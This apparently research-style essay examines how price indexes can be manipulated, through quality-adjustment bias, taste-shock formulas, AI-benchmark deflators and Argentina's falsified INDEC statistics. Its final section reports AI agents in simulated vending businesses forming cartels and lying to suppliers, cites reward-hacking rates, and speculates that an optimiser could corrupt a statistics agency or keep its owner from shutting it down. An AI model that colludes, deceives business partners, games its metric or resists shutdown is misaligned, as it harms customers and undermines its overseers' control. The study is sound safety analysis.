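Over twenty years, an upward bias of 0.37 to 0.6 points a year would make an honest optimiser's score about 7 to 11 percent too low. A dishonest optimiser could also use this bias as a respectable argument for slowing the index. To make the index rise 0.4 points a year more slowly, it could fund research on quality bias, lobby for more adjustments and cite well-known economists in support. Some researchers, for example, argue that medical prices should take health outcomes into account, and find that these prices may then have fallen over time. They may well be right, but a designer who saw the index slow down would find it hard to tell whether it had been corrected or manipulated.

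### Changed tastes

People's tastes can change even when products and prices don't. Agencies generally hold tastes fixed when they compare prices on two dates. If no price changes, a standard index stays at 1 however much people change what they buy.

*Measuring Aggregate Price Indexes with Taste Shocks* (Redding and Weinstein, 2016) proposes a price index that lets tastes vary. If people come to like a product more, each dollar spent on it brings more satisfaction, which has the same effect as a lower price. Standard indexes leave this effect out. Redding and Weinstein argue that one of them, the Sato-Vartia index, gives too little weight to falls in taste-adjusted prices and too much to rises, so it overstates the increase in the cost of living.

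In their model, the cost of living P satisfies the following equation for every product:

ln P = ln p − ln φ + (ln s)/(σ − 1),

where p is the product's price, s is its share of spending and φ is the strength of people's taste for it. Prices and shares are in the data but φ isn't. Redding and Weinstein assume that the average of ln φ over all products stays the same. Averaging the equation over the products then removes φ, and P depends only on prices, shares and σ.

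Suppose the prices of two products, A and B, never change, and σ is 3. At first people spend half their money on each, and later they spend 80 percent on A and 20 percent on B. The table shows the index under several assumptions about tastes.

| What stays the same | Index | Score on $1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taste for A | 1.265 | 791 |
| Average taste (Redding and Weinstein) | 0.894 | 1,118 |
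| Taste for B | 0.632 | 1,581 |

The same shift in purchases from B to A can accompany a rise or a fall in the cost of living. If people like A as much as ever, they have switched because B has become less enjoyable, and the cost of living has risen. If they like B as much as ever, they have switched because A has become more enjoyable, and the cost of living has fallen.

Kurtzon's *The Problem with Normalizing Preferences that Change in a Cost-of-Living Index* makes this objection in general form. Data on prices and quantities can't identify a change in tastes without an assumption like the ones in the table, and an arbitrary assumption can produce any result. One such assumption gives the ordinary Sato-Vartia index, with no bias. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* welcomed Redding and Weinstein's work but called its foundations "built on sand". It put the effect of changing tastes at about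 2 percent a year and that of Feenstra's correction for new and vanished products at about 4 percent. Together these are about ten times the Boskin Commission's figure, which covers a different range of goods.

Kurtzon's objection seems to rule out using this index to deflate a strong optimiser's wealth. With Redding and Weinstein's index, an optimiser could lower P just by persuading people to concentrate their spending on fewer products, whereas persuasion can lower a standard index only indirectly, for instance by increasing the weight of goods whose prices are about to fall.

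The optimiser could also turn people against a minor product. If a rumour cut one of ten products from 1 percent of sales to a ten-thousandth of that share, the index would fall by about 37 percent, with σ at 3 and prices unchanged. This is because the formula holds average taste constant, so it treats a sharp fall in taste for one product as a rise in taste for the other nine. The index would return to its old level once prices and spending shares did, so the effect would last only as long as the rumour, but that might be long enough for an optimiser that knew the measurement date.

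### Software and AI services

Software combines these problems because it changes constantly and often has no old version left to compare. Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026), in *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation*, explain that the US consumer price index uses a matched-model method for software. The BLS follows the price of the same item from month to month, substitutes another only when the item disappears, and makes no hedonic adjustment. This worked reasonably well for boxed software, because shops discounted the old version when a better one arrived. A subscription that updates itself has no old version to discount. If its price rises by 10 percent when the maker adds an AI assistant, the whole 10 percent counts as inflation.

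Software's weight depends heavily on the choice of deflator. It is about 0.03 percent in the consumer price index and 1.2 percent in core PCE, a price index that the Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes and the Federal Reserve watches closely. The price of the software category had fallen by about 5 percent a year for decades, but from November 2025 to March 2026 it rose at an annual rate of 73 percent. Some of the rise came from flash drives, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts in the same category as software.

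Barbarino and colleagues tried using AI progress to measure improvement in software. They compared successive versions of three families of AI models on benchmarks (standard tests of ability) and found an average improvement of 39 percent in about four months. They then had to guess how much of this reached ordinary software. Once they removed the flash drives, software inflation was 52 percent a year with no quality adjustment, 22 percent if a quarter of the improvement counted and 1 percent if half did. They present these figures as illustrations and acknowledge that benchmarks probably overstate the improvement for consumers.

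In September 2026, the BEA changed how it adjusts software spending for inflation. The software deflator now combines the consumer price index for software with producer prices for video games and web hosting, to match what the category contains (BEA, *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts*, 2026). *Not Even the Massive Changes of Methodology Can Get PCE Inflation Back* (Richter, 2026) reports that this cut software inflation for July from 21.2 to 12.3 percent. The BEA revised portfolio management and legal services at the same time. *Commerce Dept. methodology tweak could lower key inflation gauge* (Herald Business, 2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, quotes UBS economist Alan Detmeister as saying that the changes didn't seem unusual in themselves but made one wonder why the agency had chosen these items. The BEA replied that its staff made the decisions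 solely for accuracy.

Brookings' *Counting AI* suggests that agencies could experiment with adjusting software price indexes by AI benchmark scores. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) illustrates a possible effect. It builds a hedonic index of AI services from posted prices per token (a short piece of text, the unit providers charge by) and a measure of ability based on 64 benchmarks. From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell by 7 percent a year and the hedonic index by 40 percent. The average posted price rose, so the hedonic index fell only because the models on sale had become more capable.

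Zhu then removed six benchmarks that AI developers may have trained their models on, deliberately or not. The models' ranking hardly changed (its correlation with the old ranking was 0.998), but the index fell more slowly. Under two of Zhu's three ways of handling measurement error, the yearly fall shrank from 53 to 30 percent and from 59 to 32 percent. Under the third, which Zhu had chosen in advance, it shrank from 40 to 29 percent, a difference too uncertain to rely on. A hedonic index depends on how far apart the models' scores are as well as on their order, so an agency that checked only the ranking could miss a large distortion.

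An AI developer scored on wealth adjusted by such an index could lower the index by training its models on the benchmarks. One product might be enough. Zhu's index fell by about 21 percent in its largest monthly fall, and by one calculation a single small model, GPT-5 nano, accounted for 43 percent of that fall. The index gives no weight to sales, so a cheap model with high test scores could move the index even if few people used the model. The developer could also charge less per token and build models that use more tokens for each task. Zhu's data do not establish that the quality-adjusted price of a completed task fell.

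In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score and finds that it falls 13-fold a year. The next table shows how much the choice of measure would matter if AI services had a constant 2 percent share of a chained index and these rates continued for ten years, which nobody should expect.

| Measure of AI prices | Yearly fall | Effect on the index after one year | After ten years |
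| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matched models | 7% | −0.1% | −1.3% |
| Zhu's hedonic index | 40% | −0.8% | −7.7% |
| Cheapest way to reach a score | 92% | −1.8% | −17.0% |

AI services still have a weight far below 2 percent in most consumer price indexes. MLex's *Cloud, software services to replace peanuts in proposed South Korea CPI basket* (2026) reports that South Korea plans to add cloud storage and software subscriptions to its basket. *Ukraine's Statistics Service to update consumer set, may include online subscriptions* reports that the head of the service did not expect to include a ChatGPT subscription in the next update.

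## Political control of the statistics agency: Argentina, 2007–2015

An optimiser that controlled the statistics agency could choose the figure the agency published, without having to subsidise goods, exploit a formula or redesign phones. Argentina's government had something close to this control from 2007 to 2015, when official inflation averaged about 10 percentage points a year less than unofficial estimates.

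### Taking over the agency

Argentina's economy recovered quickly after collapsing in 2001–02, and by 2005 prices were rising by 12.3 percent a year. President Néstor Kirchner's government responded with price controls and boycotts of some retailers. It also pressured INDEC, the national statistics agency, whose main consumer price index covered greater Buenos Aires. *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016) begins its timeline in February 2006, when Guillermo Moreno, the official in charge of domestic trade, tried to get confidential price data.

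The government wanted to know which shops were in the sample. It also asked INDEC to automatically give less weight to items with higher inflation, and to use the prices on its price-control lists even when the sampled shops didn't have the goods. Graciela Bevacqua, the statistician in charge of the index, refused to identify the shops. According to Knowledge at Wharton, she left on 29 January 2007. Beatriz Paglieri, whom the government had sent to the agency earlier that month, replaced her.

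INDEC's staff updated their estimate of the month's inflation every week. The prosecutors Luciani and Ipohorski Lenkiewicz (2024) list the January estimates in *Alegato Causa N° 5197/2007 Manipulación de datos en el INDEC*, which outlines their case against Moreno, Paglieri and two others.

| January 2007 | Estimated rise in prices since December |
| --- | --- |
| Week 1 | 1.5% |
| Week 2 | 2.1% |
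| Week 3, before Paglieri arrived | 2.1% |
| Week 3, after Paglieri arrived | 1.5% |
| Week 4, after Bevacqua's removal | 1.1% |

INDEC published an inflation figure of 1.1 percent on 5 February. The most suspicious numbers are the two for the third week, which cover the same period but differ by 0.6 points. Within four days, newspapers were explaining how the new managers had reached the final figure. The chief of cabinet, Alberto Fernández, replied that manipulation was impossible because so many officials took part in the calculation. La Nación's *Acusan al Gobierno de manipular datos del Indec* reported both the accusations and the denial.

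A large staff makes falsification harder, but the government could remove employees who objected. By November 2007, it had dismissed between 13 and 19 employees, depending on the count, GlobalCapital reported. Official inflation for 2007 was 8.5 percent, down from 9.8 percent in 2006, while private estimates in September ranged from 15 to 20 percent. In July, courts had raided INDEC's offices to seize documents. Kirchner alleged a plot to push the index up (MercoPress, *Kirchner claims there's a plot to hike inflation indexes*, 2007).

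Cristina Fernández de Kirchner succeeded her husband as president in December 2007, after promising in her campaign to reform INDEC, the statistics agency. In June 2008 INDEC introduced a new index with different weights and a rule for dropping products whose prices rose too sharply. It had already stopped publishing a national index based on data from seven provinces.

The government then acted against people who published their own inflation figures. In February 2011 Moreno wrote to more than half a dozen consultancies, giving them 48 hours to explain their methods, and INDEC itself reviewed the answers. The letters relied on a law against misleading advertising. The government fined Bevacqua, who had started her own index, and several firms about 500,000 pesos each, and at least one firm stopped publishing. Opposition members of Congress, who were immune from prosecution, began to publish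 an average of the private estimates. A judge rejected the fines in May, but in September the government threatened the economists with criminal charges.

The International Monetary Fund censured Argentina in February 2013 for the poor quality of its statistics. A year later INDEC launched a new index, which showed inflation of 3.7 percent for January 2014, according to El Cronista, against 4.61 percent in the opposition's average. The gap was much smaller than before, but within a few months the official figures were again too low. The underreporting ended only when the opposition won the presidency in late 2015.

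### Repairs and trials

The new head of INDEC, Jorge Todesca, compared the agency to scorched earth and suspended the index. Bevacqua came back as technical director and estimated that a credible replacement would take about eight months, but the government wanted one in two. She refused and lost her job again in February 2016 (*Price Index Row Costs Statistician Her Job, Yet Again*, Amstat News, 2016). While the index was suspended, INDEC referred the public to indexes from the city of Buenos Aires and the province of San Luis. It resumed its own index later that year, with weights from a 2004 survey of household spending.

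In August 2024 a court gave Moreno a three-year suspended sentence and barred him from public office for six years, the Buenos Aires Times reported. An appeal court upheld the conviction in 2025. According to La Voz, the judges found that from Easter 2006 to January 2007 he had abused his position by pressing officials for secret data and changes to how they compiled the index. They rejected the prosecutors' request to add a conviction for falsifying public documents. Moreno has said on television that the courts cleared him of manipulating data, which is true of the falsification charge but omits their finding that he pressured the agency.

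### How officials lowered the figure

The reported techniques cover nearly every step in making an index.

| Step | What officials did, or asked the staff to do |
| --- | --- |
| Choosing goods | Drop products whose prices jumped; leave out domestic service; give food more weight |
| Recording prices | Use government-agreed prices instead of those that collectors found |
| Combining prices | Drop decimals; put caps on price changes in the software |
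| Publishing | Replace a province's figure; withhold detailed series |

Some of these accounts come from prosecutors or from statisticians who lost their jobs, so they aren't neutral. But several of the techniques are worth considering separately because they would produce calculations that look legitimate.

Bevacqua says Moreno wanted her to drop the decimals from the monthly figures instead of rounding them. The Economist's *The price of cooking the books* (2012) calculates that inflation of 1 percent a month compounds to 12.7 percent a year, while 1.9 percent a month compounds to 25.3 percent. If every first decimal is equally likely, dropping it removes 0.45 points a month on average, or more than 5 points a year, whereas rounding has almost no effect. INDEC kept publishing figures with a decimal place, so it apparently didn't adopt the change.

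For January 2007, INDEC's new managers argued that the agency had too little information on tourism. They replaced the prices collectors had found with prices from agreements between the government and the tourist industry, and the recorded change over twelve months was zero. For private health plans, they used a 2 percent increase that applied only to customers who accepted a new charge for each treatment. Customers who kept their existing plan had to pay 20 percent more. The index therefore treated the old plan and a worse one as the same product.

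The rule for dropping products could have produced much of the gap between official and actual inflation without any false prices. Suppose an index covers 100 goods with equal weights. Each month, a different five goods rise by 20 percent and the other 95 rise by 1 percent. Inflation is then 1.95 percent a month, or about 26 percent a year. An index that leaves out the five that jumped each month shows 12.7 percent a year.

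Ana María Edwin, who ran INDEC at the time, defended the rule by saying that poor people stop buying tomatoes when they become expensive. Shoppers do switch, and a sound index can allow for it. But a shopper who switches from tomatoes to a less appealing food is still worse off, and INDEC's rule counted that loss as zero. The rule also removed large price rises but kept large falls, whereas a trimmed mean removes both.

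A cap on price changes works in a similar way. If nine prices rise by 1 percent and one rises by 20 percent, the average rise is 2.9 percent. If the software caps every increase at 5 percent, the average falls to 1.4 percent. The BLS's bounds on price changes are so wide that they mostly catch errors, but a cap tight enough to affect ordinary inflation can be used to manipulate the index.

The clearest reported case of an invented figure is the inflation rate for the province of Mendoza. Cavallo and colleagues record that INDEC changed the rate before publishing it in September 2007. Julio Cobos, the province's governor and an ally of the Kirchners, had to admit that INDEC's figure was only half that of his own statistical office. The prosecutors charged the defendants with falsifying this figure and destroying INDEC's original database.

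The Economist observed that INDEC's inflation rate rose and fell with the rate from PriceStats, a private firm that tracks online prices. This suggests that officials usually started from real data and scaled them down. Scaling would preserve the pattern of monthly changes, so someone who looked only at the correlation between the two series might not notice much wrong.

### Who gained

Bevacqua believes the main motive was the presidential election of October 2007, when voters had begun to worry about inflation. She also says that one official told her the aim was to underpay foreign holders of inflation-linked bonds.

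About 42 percent of Argentina's public debt was indexed to inflation in 2007, and Fernández de Kirchner acknowledged that each extra percentage point of inflation cost the government more than $400 million. At that rate, understating inflation by 10 points would save about $4 billion a year. In 2011 the economist Miguel Kiguel, a former finance secretary, estimated that the manipulation had reduced the debt by $22 billion and interest payments by $800 million, according to GlobalCapital's *ARGENTINA*.

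Another economist, Eric Ritondale, put the saving in 2007 at about $500 million. The Economist article that quoted him, reprinted in MercoPress' *The Economist and latest “hocus-pocus” from the Kirchners* (2008), doesn't explain the figure. He may have counted only payments due that year, but indexation also adds to the amount a government must eventually repay. Kiguel's estimate suggests that the government saved far more on eventual repayments than on that year's payments.

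The government lost much of this money in other ways. Investors demanded higher interest, and in 2008 the government paid 15 percent on new debt sold to Venezuela. People withdrew bank deposits and moved money abroad, and in 2011 the government imposed exchange controls. By then the state pension system held most of the public debt, so Argentine pensioners lost the most from the false index. The manipulation may have cost the government more than it gained, but nobody has added up all the effects, and the capital flight also had other causes.

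### The side effect on measured growth

A false price index also distorts figures that depend on it. Statisticians estimate real GDP by dividing money GDP by a deflator, so a deflator that rises too slowly makes the economy appear to grow faster than it did.

In 2012, Argentina's official consumer price inflation was about 10 percent, but the GDP deflator, which had closely tracked the consumer price index before 2007, rose by nearly 20 percent. Cavallo and colleagues explain that a 10 percent rise in the deflator would have implied implausible real growth of more than 15 percent. For the same growth in money GDP, a smaller rise in the deflator means higher real growth. If money GDP grows by 26.5 percent, for example, a 20 percent rise in the deflator gives real growth of about 5 percent, while a 10 percent rise gives 15 percent, which few countries have ever achieved.

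High reported growth would have been expensive as well as implausible, because Argentina had issued GDP warrants, securities that paid out only if the economy grew fast enough. A lower deflator would have saved money on the inflation-linked bonds but, by raising reported growth, increased the payments on the warrants. Cavallo and colleagues report that the government also falsified GDP, partly to avoid paying on the warrants. The conflict between its creditors' interests gave them little protection because the government could control both numbers.

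La Nación reported that by 2008 the false prices had also distorted official figures on consumption, economic activity and social conditions. Anyone checking the price index against these statistics first had to work out which of them depended on it.

### What it did to real wealth

By early 2012, the official index had risen by 44 percent since the start of 2007, and PriceStats's index had risen by 137 percent. Real wealth in pesos would therefore look too large by a factor of

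2.37 / 1.44 = 1.65,

or 65 percent. A fund manager who turned 1 million pesos into 2 million over this period would have a score of 1.39 million with the official index and 0.84 million with PriceStats's. The manager would appear to have made the owner 39 percent richer, although the owner could buy about 16 percent less.

The error in the official index had built up at about 10 percent a year and kept growing. INDEC reported total inflation of 65 percent over six years, while the provinces' indexes showed 230 percent, according to a document from Spain's labour ministry (Ministerio de Trabajo y Economía Social). By those figures, an optimiser's score would be twice as high under the official index as under the provinces' indexes.

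PriceStats isn't perfectly independent evidence, since Alberto Cavallo helped found the academic project it grew from, and its prices come mostly from large retailers. But Bevacqua's index, the provincial indexes and the opposition's average all gave similar results. Wage data also suggest that official inflation was too low. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires found that official figures showed wages rising by 80 percent and prices by 28 percent between March 2007 and April 2010. That would mean real wages rose by 41 percent in three years, which the researchers found hard to explain without a large increase in productivity.

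### The agency's defence

INDEC's leaders said they had corrected an index that used to be too high. Edwin suggested that the earlier staff had inflated it to benefit bondholders, and pointed out that before 2007 it had ignored the prices agreed between Moreno and retailers. In *The case of INDEC in Argentina shows that statistical neutrality is an unachievable ideal*, Itzcovich (2017), who directed INDEC in 2014–15, likewise writes that the index had shown a clear upward trend and that from 2007 the agency only adapted its methods to conditions in the country.

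Edwin has a point about agreed prices, since the index should record them if shops really charge them. Cavallo and colleagues found that most of the goods covered by a later round of price controls, in 2013, were on sale at the agreed prices. But price collectors visit shops to find out what they charge, and a statistician who replaces the results with the agreed prices is assuming that shops charge them.

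The claim that the old index was biased upward fits the data badly. Correcting such a bias should have brought the index closer to other measures, but it moved away from all of them in the month of the takeover. The University of Buenos Aires researchers compared it with the indexes of three provinces and found that R², the share of variation that the two sets of figures have in common, fell from 0.67 before 2007 to 0.35 afterwards. The provincial index that Cavallo and colleagues use is weaker evidence because they chose its weights to match the official index before 2007, which guaranteed some agreement in those years.

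Itzcovich argues more broadly that no statistic is neutral. The peso was worth exactly one dollar in the 1990s, and INDEC's basket at the end of that decade included clothes, flowers and foreign holidays priced in dollars, which he thinks kept measured inflation low. He also argues that measuring poverty only by income suited governments that were cutting public services, because the cuts then didn't show in the figures. These are reasonable examples of how a choice of method can favour a policy.

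Other officials drew a stronger conclusion from the same idea. In *Statistical policy in Argentina* (Lindenboim and Beker, 2013), a pair of articles, former INDEC director Victor Beker describes the agency's doctrine of the "militant statistic". The head of the household survey had called for an end to the worship of neutral indicators. Beker says staff then took the lack of neutrality as permission to produce figures that would create favourable expectations of the government. He opposed these managers, so his account of their reasoning may be uncharitable.

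Sociologists have also treated the dispute as more than technical. Lury and Gross, in *The downs and ups of the consumer price index in Argentina*, describe a controversy that was political, legal and technical at once. Daniel and Lanata Briones (2019), in *Battles over numbers*, argue that the index became the object of a political struggle rather than a methodological controversy. This is a plausible account of the fight over the figure, but if the dispute wasn't really about methods, INDEC's leaders can't defend the figures as an adjustment of methods.

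The contestable choices that statisticians have to make, such as whose spending to use for the weights, also can't explain the size of the gap. In the United States, the choice between the richest and poorest households' baskets changes the score by about 5 percent over 18 years, while Argentina's official index changed it by 65 percent in five. An agency can also make these choices before it sees the result, but INDEC's new managers changed the treatment of tourism and health plans mid-month, after two weekly estimates had come out at 2.1 percent.

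### Who believed the index

Cavallo and colleagues studied how far the false figures misled ordinary people. They first compared official inflation with a monthly survey of how much inflation households expected over the next year. Soon after the takeover, households' expectations moved away from official inflation and settled close to unofficial estimates.

This could have happened because people ignored the official figures, or because they corrected them. To tell the two apart, Cavallo and colleagues ran an experiment in December 2012 with 3,138 people in an online opinion survey. A control group received no information. Everyone else read one sentence saying that annual inflation was about 10, 20 or 30 percent, according to either an official or an unofficial source. Participants then estimated past and future inflation.

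The researchers' model says that a rational reader forms a new belief about inflation as a weighted average:

π₁ = (1 − ω₁ − ω₂)π₀ + ω₁u + ω₂(o − b).

Here π₀ is the person's earlier belief, u is an unofficial figure, o is an official figure, and ω₁ and ω₂ are weights that depend on how precise each figure seems. The term b is the bias the person expects in official figures. If b is −10 points, an official report of 10 percent should have about the same effect as an unofficial report of 20 percent. The table shows average beliefs about inflation over the previous twelve months. The control group's average was 28.3 percent.

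| Rate in the message | Official source | Unofficial source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 28.5% | 26.4% |
| 20% | 33.6% | 28.9% |
| 30% | 42.1% | 34.8% |

Respondents took official figures into account, since those who saw a higher one gave a higher answer, but they added roughly the 10 points that INDEC was leaving out. An official 10 percent had nearly the same effect as an unofficial 20 percent (28.5 against 28.9), and an official 20 percent had nearly the same effect as an unofficial 30 percent (33.6 against 34.8).

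The experiment's sample was unrepresentative. About 61 percent had a degree, against 16 percent of adults, and only 24 percent had voted for Fernández de Kirchner, against 54 percent in the election. The results were similar when the researchers reweighted the sample, but reweighting can't correct the results if the government supporters who answered differ from those who didn't. In an earlier study, the same researchers found that only about half of people's reaction to this kind of message was genuine. The rest came from effects such as anchoring, in which people's answers shift towards any number they are shown. Anchoring can't explain the difference between the two columns, though, because people in the same row saw the same number.

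In a published comment on the paper, Stefan Nagel raised another problem. The government's consumer price index showed 10 percent inflation, so the researchers took the official figures of 20 and 30 percent from the GDP deflator and wage growth, respectively, without telling respondents. The comparison works as intended only if respondents assumed that all three figures measured consumer price inflation. This makes the results for the 20 and 30 percent figures harder to interpret, but not those for the 10 percent figure.

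Freezing prices did not lower households' inflation expectations either. In February 2013 the government froze the prices of hundreds of supermarket products, choosing goods with a large weight in the index and brands with large market shares. Inflation as measured by PriceStats fell from 25.8 percent in January to 17.7 percent in May, but households still expected about 30 percent. Interviewers outside supermarkets scanned shoppers' receipts and asked what the same products had cost a year earlier. Prices had risen by 1.9 percent for controlled goods and 21.7 percent for the others, but shoppers remembered similar increases for both.

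Large organisations did not believe the official figures either. Unions, including some in the public sector, used independent estimates in pay negotiations. The education ministry agreed to 30 percent raises for teachers in early 2011, when official inflation was 10 percent. According to foreign investors, even the central bank gave presentations that implied inflation of about 20 percent.

Holders of inflation-linked bonds knew by February 2007 that the index was probably false, and the market price of the bonds fell, but the government still calculated its payments from the published index. Similarly, if an optimiser's score is wealth divided by the official index, understating the index raises the score whether or not anybody believes the figure.

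### The delayed basket of 2026

The weights from 2004 were still in use twenty years later. Cigarettes, newspapers, DVDs and landline phones had an important place in the basket (Fortune, 2026). INDEC had newer weights from a 2017–18 survey and planned to publish its first index with them on 10 February 2026.

On 2 February INDEC's head, Marco Lavagna, resigned. MercoPress (2026) reported that Luis Caputo, the economy minister, then postponed the new index until disinflation was secure, without giving a date. Caputo attributed the resignation to a disagreement with President Javier Milei over timing and said the change would make almost no difference. In a LinkedIn post on the Argentine index (2026), the American Statistical Association accused the government of interfering again and noted that the new method had been ready for more than a year.

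The government denied any interference. Caputo wrote that the postponed index would have shown January inflation a tenth of a point lower than the current index did. This supports his claim that the switch made little difference that month, but El Cronista pointed out that it also showed someone had given him sensitive data in advance.

Private consultancies have estimated what inflation would have been with the updated basket. Elonce's *Inflación* gives figures from the firm Equilibra for the presidencies of Alberto Fernández, the former chief of cabinet, and his successor. El Ancasti's *La inflación acumulada habría sido 15,5 puntos mayor con el índice actualizado* reports an estimate by the firm Qualy, and Núñez (2026), in *Inflación*, gives the latest annual comparison. The last column shows how much higher or lower an optimiser's score would be with the old basket than with the updated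 one.

| Period | Old basket | Updated basket | Effect on the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fernández's presidency, 2019–2023 | 931% | 891% | −3.9% |
| Milei's presidency, to December 2025 | 259% | 270% | +3.1% |
| Milei's presidency, to about August 2026 | 328.8% | 344.3% | +3.6% |
| Latest year, as of October 2026 | 33.4% | 36.2% | +2.1% |

The old basket made inflation look higher under Fernández and lower under Milei than the newer one does, largely because the newer basket gives more weight to utilities and transport, whose prices have risen quickly under Milei. A government that controls when to switch can therefore keep whichever basket suits it. Buenos Aires Times' *Lies, damned lies and statistics* (2026) suggests that the government was thinking ahead, because it planned further increases in utility bills, which would raise the new index more than the old one.

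The column also calls the episode child's play compared with the Kirchners' falsification. The distortion is indeed smaller, about 2 percent a year instead of 10, and there is no evidence that anyone has altered the recorded prices. But delaying new weights may be the better method for an optimiser, because an agency can always find a respectable reason to wait a little longer, and a gain of 2 percent a year compounds to nearly 50 percent in twenty years if it lasts.

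### How an artificial optimiser would differ

Argentina's officials first asked for changes that a statistician might conceivably have accepted, such as different substitution rules, and took over the agency when the staff refused. An artificial optimiser looking for the cheapest way to lower an index might well proceed in the same order. Falsification also has a cost advantage over subsidies, because the cost of replacing a few managers or altering a database doesn't depend on how much people spend.

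The government wanted people to believe the figure, or at least not to ridicule it, so it kept official inflation near 10 percent and let the GDP deflator rise faster. An optimiser might have no such reason for restraint. If it is scored only on W/P, it gains from every further fall in P, and if nothing penalises an absurd figure, it would do best to push the index as close to zero as it could. If its owner would notice and change the deflator, it would have a reason to keep the figure plausible, much as the government did, and the delayed basket would be a better model of its behaviour than the falsified index.

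Argentina paid more to borrow because it had cheated its lenders, and its own pension funds held the bonds. An optimiser with no debts and its wealth in foreign shares could have lowered the Argentine index without bearing much of the damage, which would have fallen on pensioners, wage earners and savers.

An optimiser would usually have less authority than a government, though. Kirchner could appoint Paglieri by decree, whereas a private fund or an AI system would need to bribe officials, lobby for friendly appointments or break into the agency's computers. The government also depended on INDEC's employees, who could refuse to cooperate or speak out. They told the public what had happened, protested every month for years and later gave evidence in court. An AI system that could change the data directly might need no accomplices, so there might be no witnesses.

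The manipulation in Argentina continued for almost nine years after newspapers had described the methods. It lasted through a court raid, a critical university report and the IMF's censure, until voters elected a different government. Moreno was convicted nine years after the election. The owner of an artificial optimiser could replace the deflator or shut the system down much sooner, but only if the optimiser had not gained control over that decision too.

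## How current AI systems behave when scored on money or tests

Argentina's officials had a motive to manipulate the price index because they wanted to win an election and reduce a debt. An AI system scored on real wealth could also raise its score by manipulating the index, but it might not find that strategy, or might find it and not use it. The most relevant evidence comes from simulated businesses that AI agents run for profit, and from tests on which AI models have cheated.

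### A vending machine business

Andon Labs, a company, tests AI agents by having them run small businesses, some simulated and some real. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. It looks for wholesalers online, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The instructions say that only the final bank balance counts. This balance is not adjusted for inflation.

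In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each has its own score.

The balances rose quickly in 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000, and its successor Opus 5 set a record of $11,182 in the summer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later reached $15,515. In November, *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reported a balance of $16,484 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. These results are still well below the roughly $63,000 that a strong human strategy could make, according to an Andon Labs estimate cited by Epoch AI.

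### Price-fixing and false quotes

Agents in the Arena have often tried to control each other's prices. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes how Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 agreed with its rivals to fix prices and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 percent. It also threatened a price war against agents that undercut the agreed prices.

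In a separate set of business simulations, reported in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap this large would still occur by chance about one time in ten, so this is only moderate evidence of a difference. In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later considered proposing it as "market stabilization".

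Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it also broke 11 truces, while OpenAI's model broke two and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, broke one. According to TechFeed, Opus 5 also started wholesaling without being told to, and offered its competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail pricing.

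Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the next Claude model, Opus 5.5, behaved differently. It considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. But it lied to suppliers about prices. In one run it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were its previous distributor's prices. In another it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the supplier matched the false price.

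These lies are probably the closest that Vending-Bench comes to manipulating an index. If a shop sent a statistics agency a price list scaled by 0.79, the agency would record a 21 percent fall that no customer had seen. Argentina's officials seem to have scaled down real data in much the same way. Models also recall prices incorrectly, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up.

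| Model | Mean balance | Conduct Andon Labs reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in every Arena game |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; hid duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion; lied to suppliers; refused refunds |

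The model with the cleanest record in this table also earned the most. GPT-5.6 Sol won despite paying customers $655 in refunds over six Arena games, while Opus 5 paid $8.54. Fable 5 was the only model to start price-fixing in its Arena games, and it finished last.

Apart from some price-fixing, Andon Labs found none of the deception in Opus 4.8 that it had seen in earlier Claude models. Opus 4.8 also earned much less than those models, but mainly because of incompetence rather than honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, accepted prices about twice as high and often left its machine mostly empty. When it turned down a dishonest plan, it seemed to do so to avoid a penalty, so it may not refuse such plans where nobody imposes one.

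The weak link between misconduct and earnings shouldn't reassure a designer much. A lie to a supplier may not lead to a better price, and a cartel may collapse, but if the score is wealth divided by the price index, a 1 percent fall in the index raises the score by about 1 percent if wealth is unchanged.

### Cheating on tests

Reward hacking in tests is a better guide than price-fixing to whether an AI system would falsify an index, because an agent that fixes prices makes real profits rather than tampering with the measure. Most of the evidence on reward hacking comes from programming tasks that software marks automatically.

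*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects recent findings for MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI. In a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the rate of reward hacking was 80 percent with the original instructions, 70 percent when the instructions asked the model not to reward hack, and 95 percent when they asked it to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended. So a designer can't rely on instructions to leave the price index alone.

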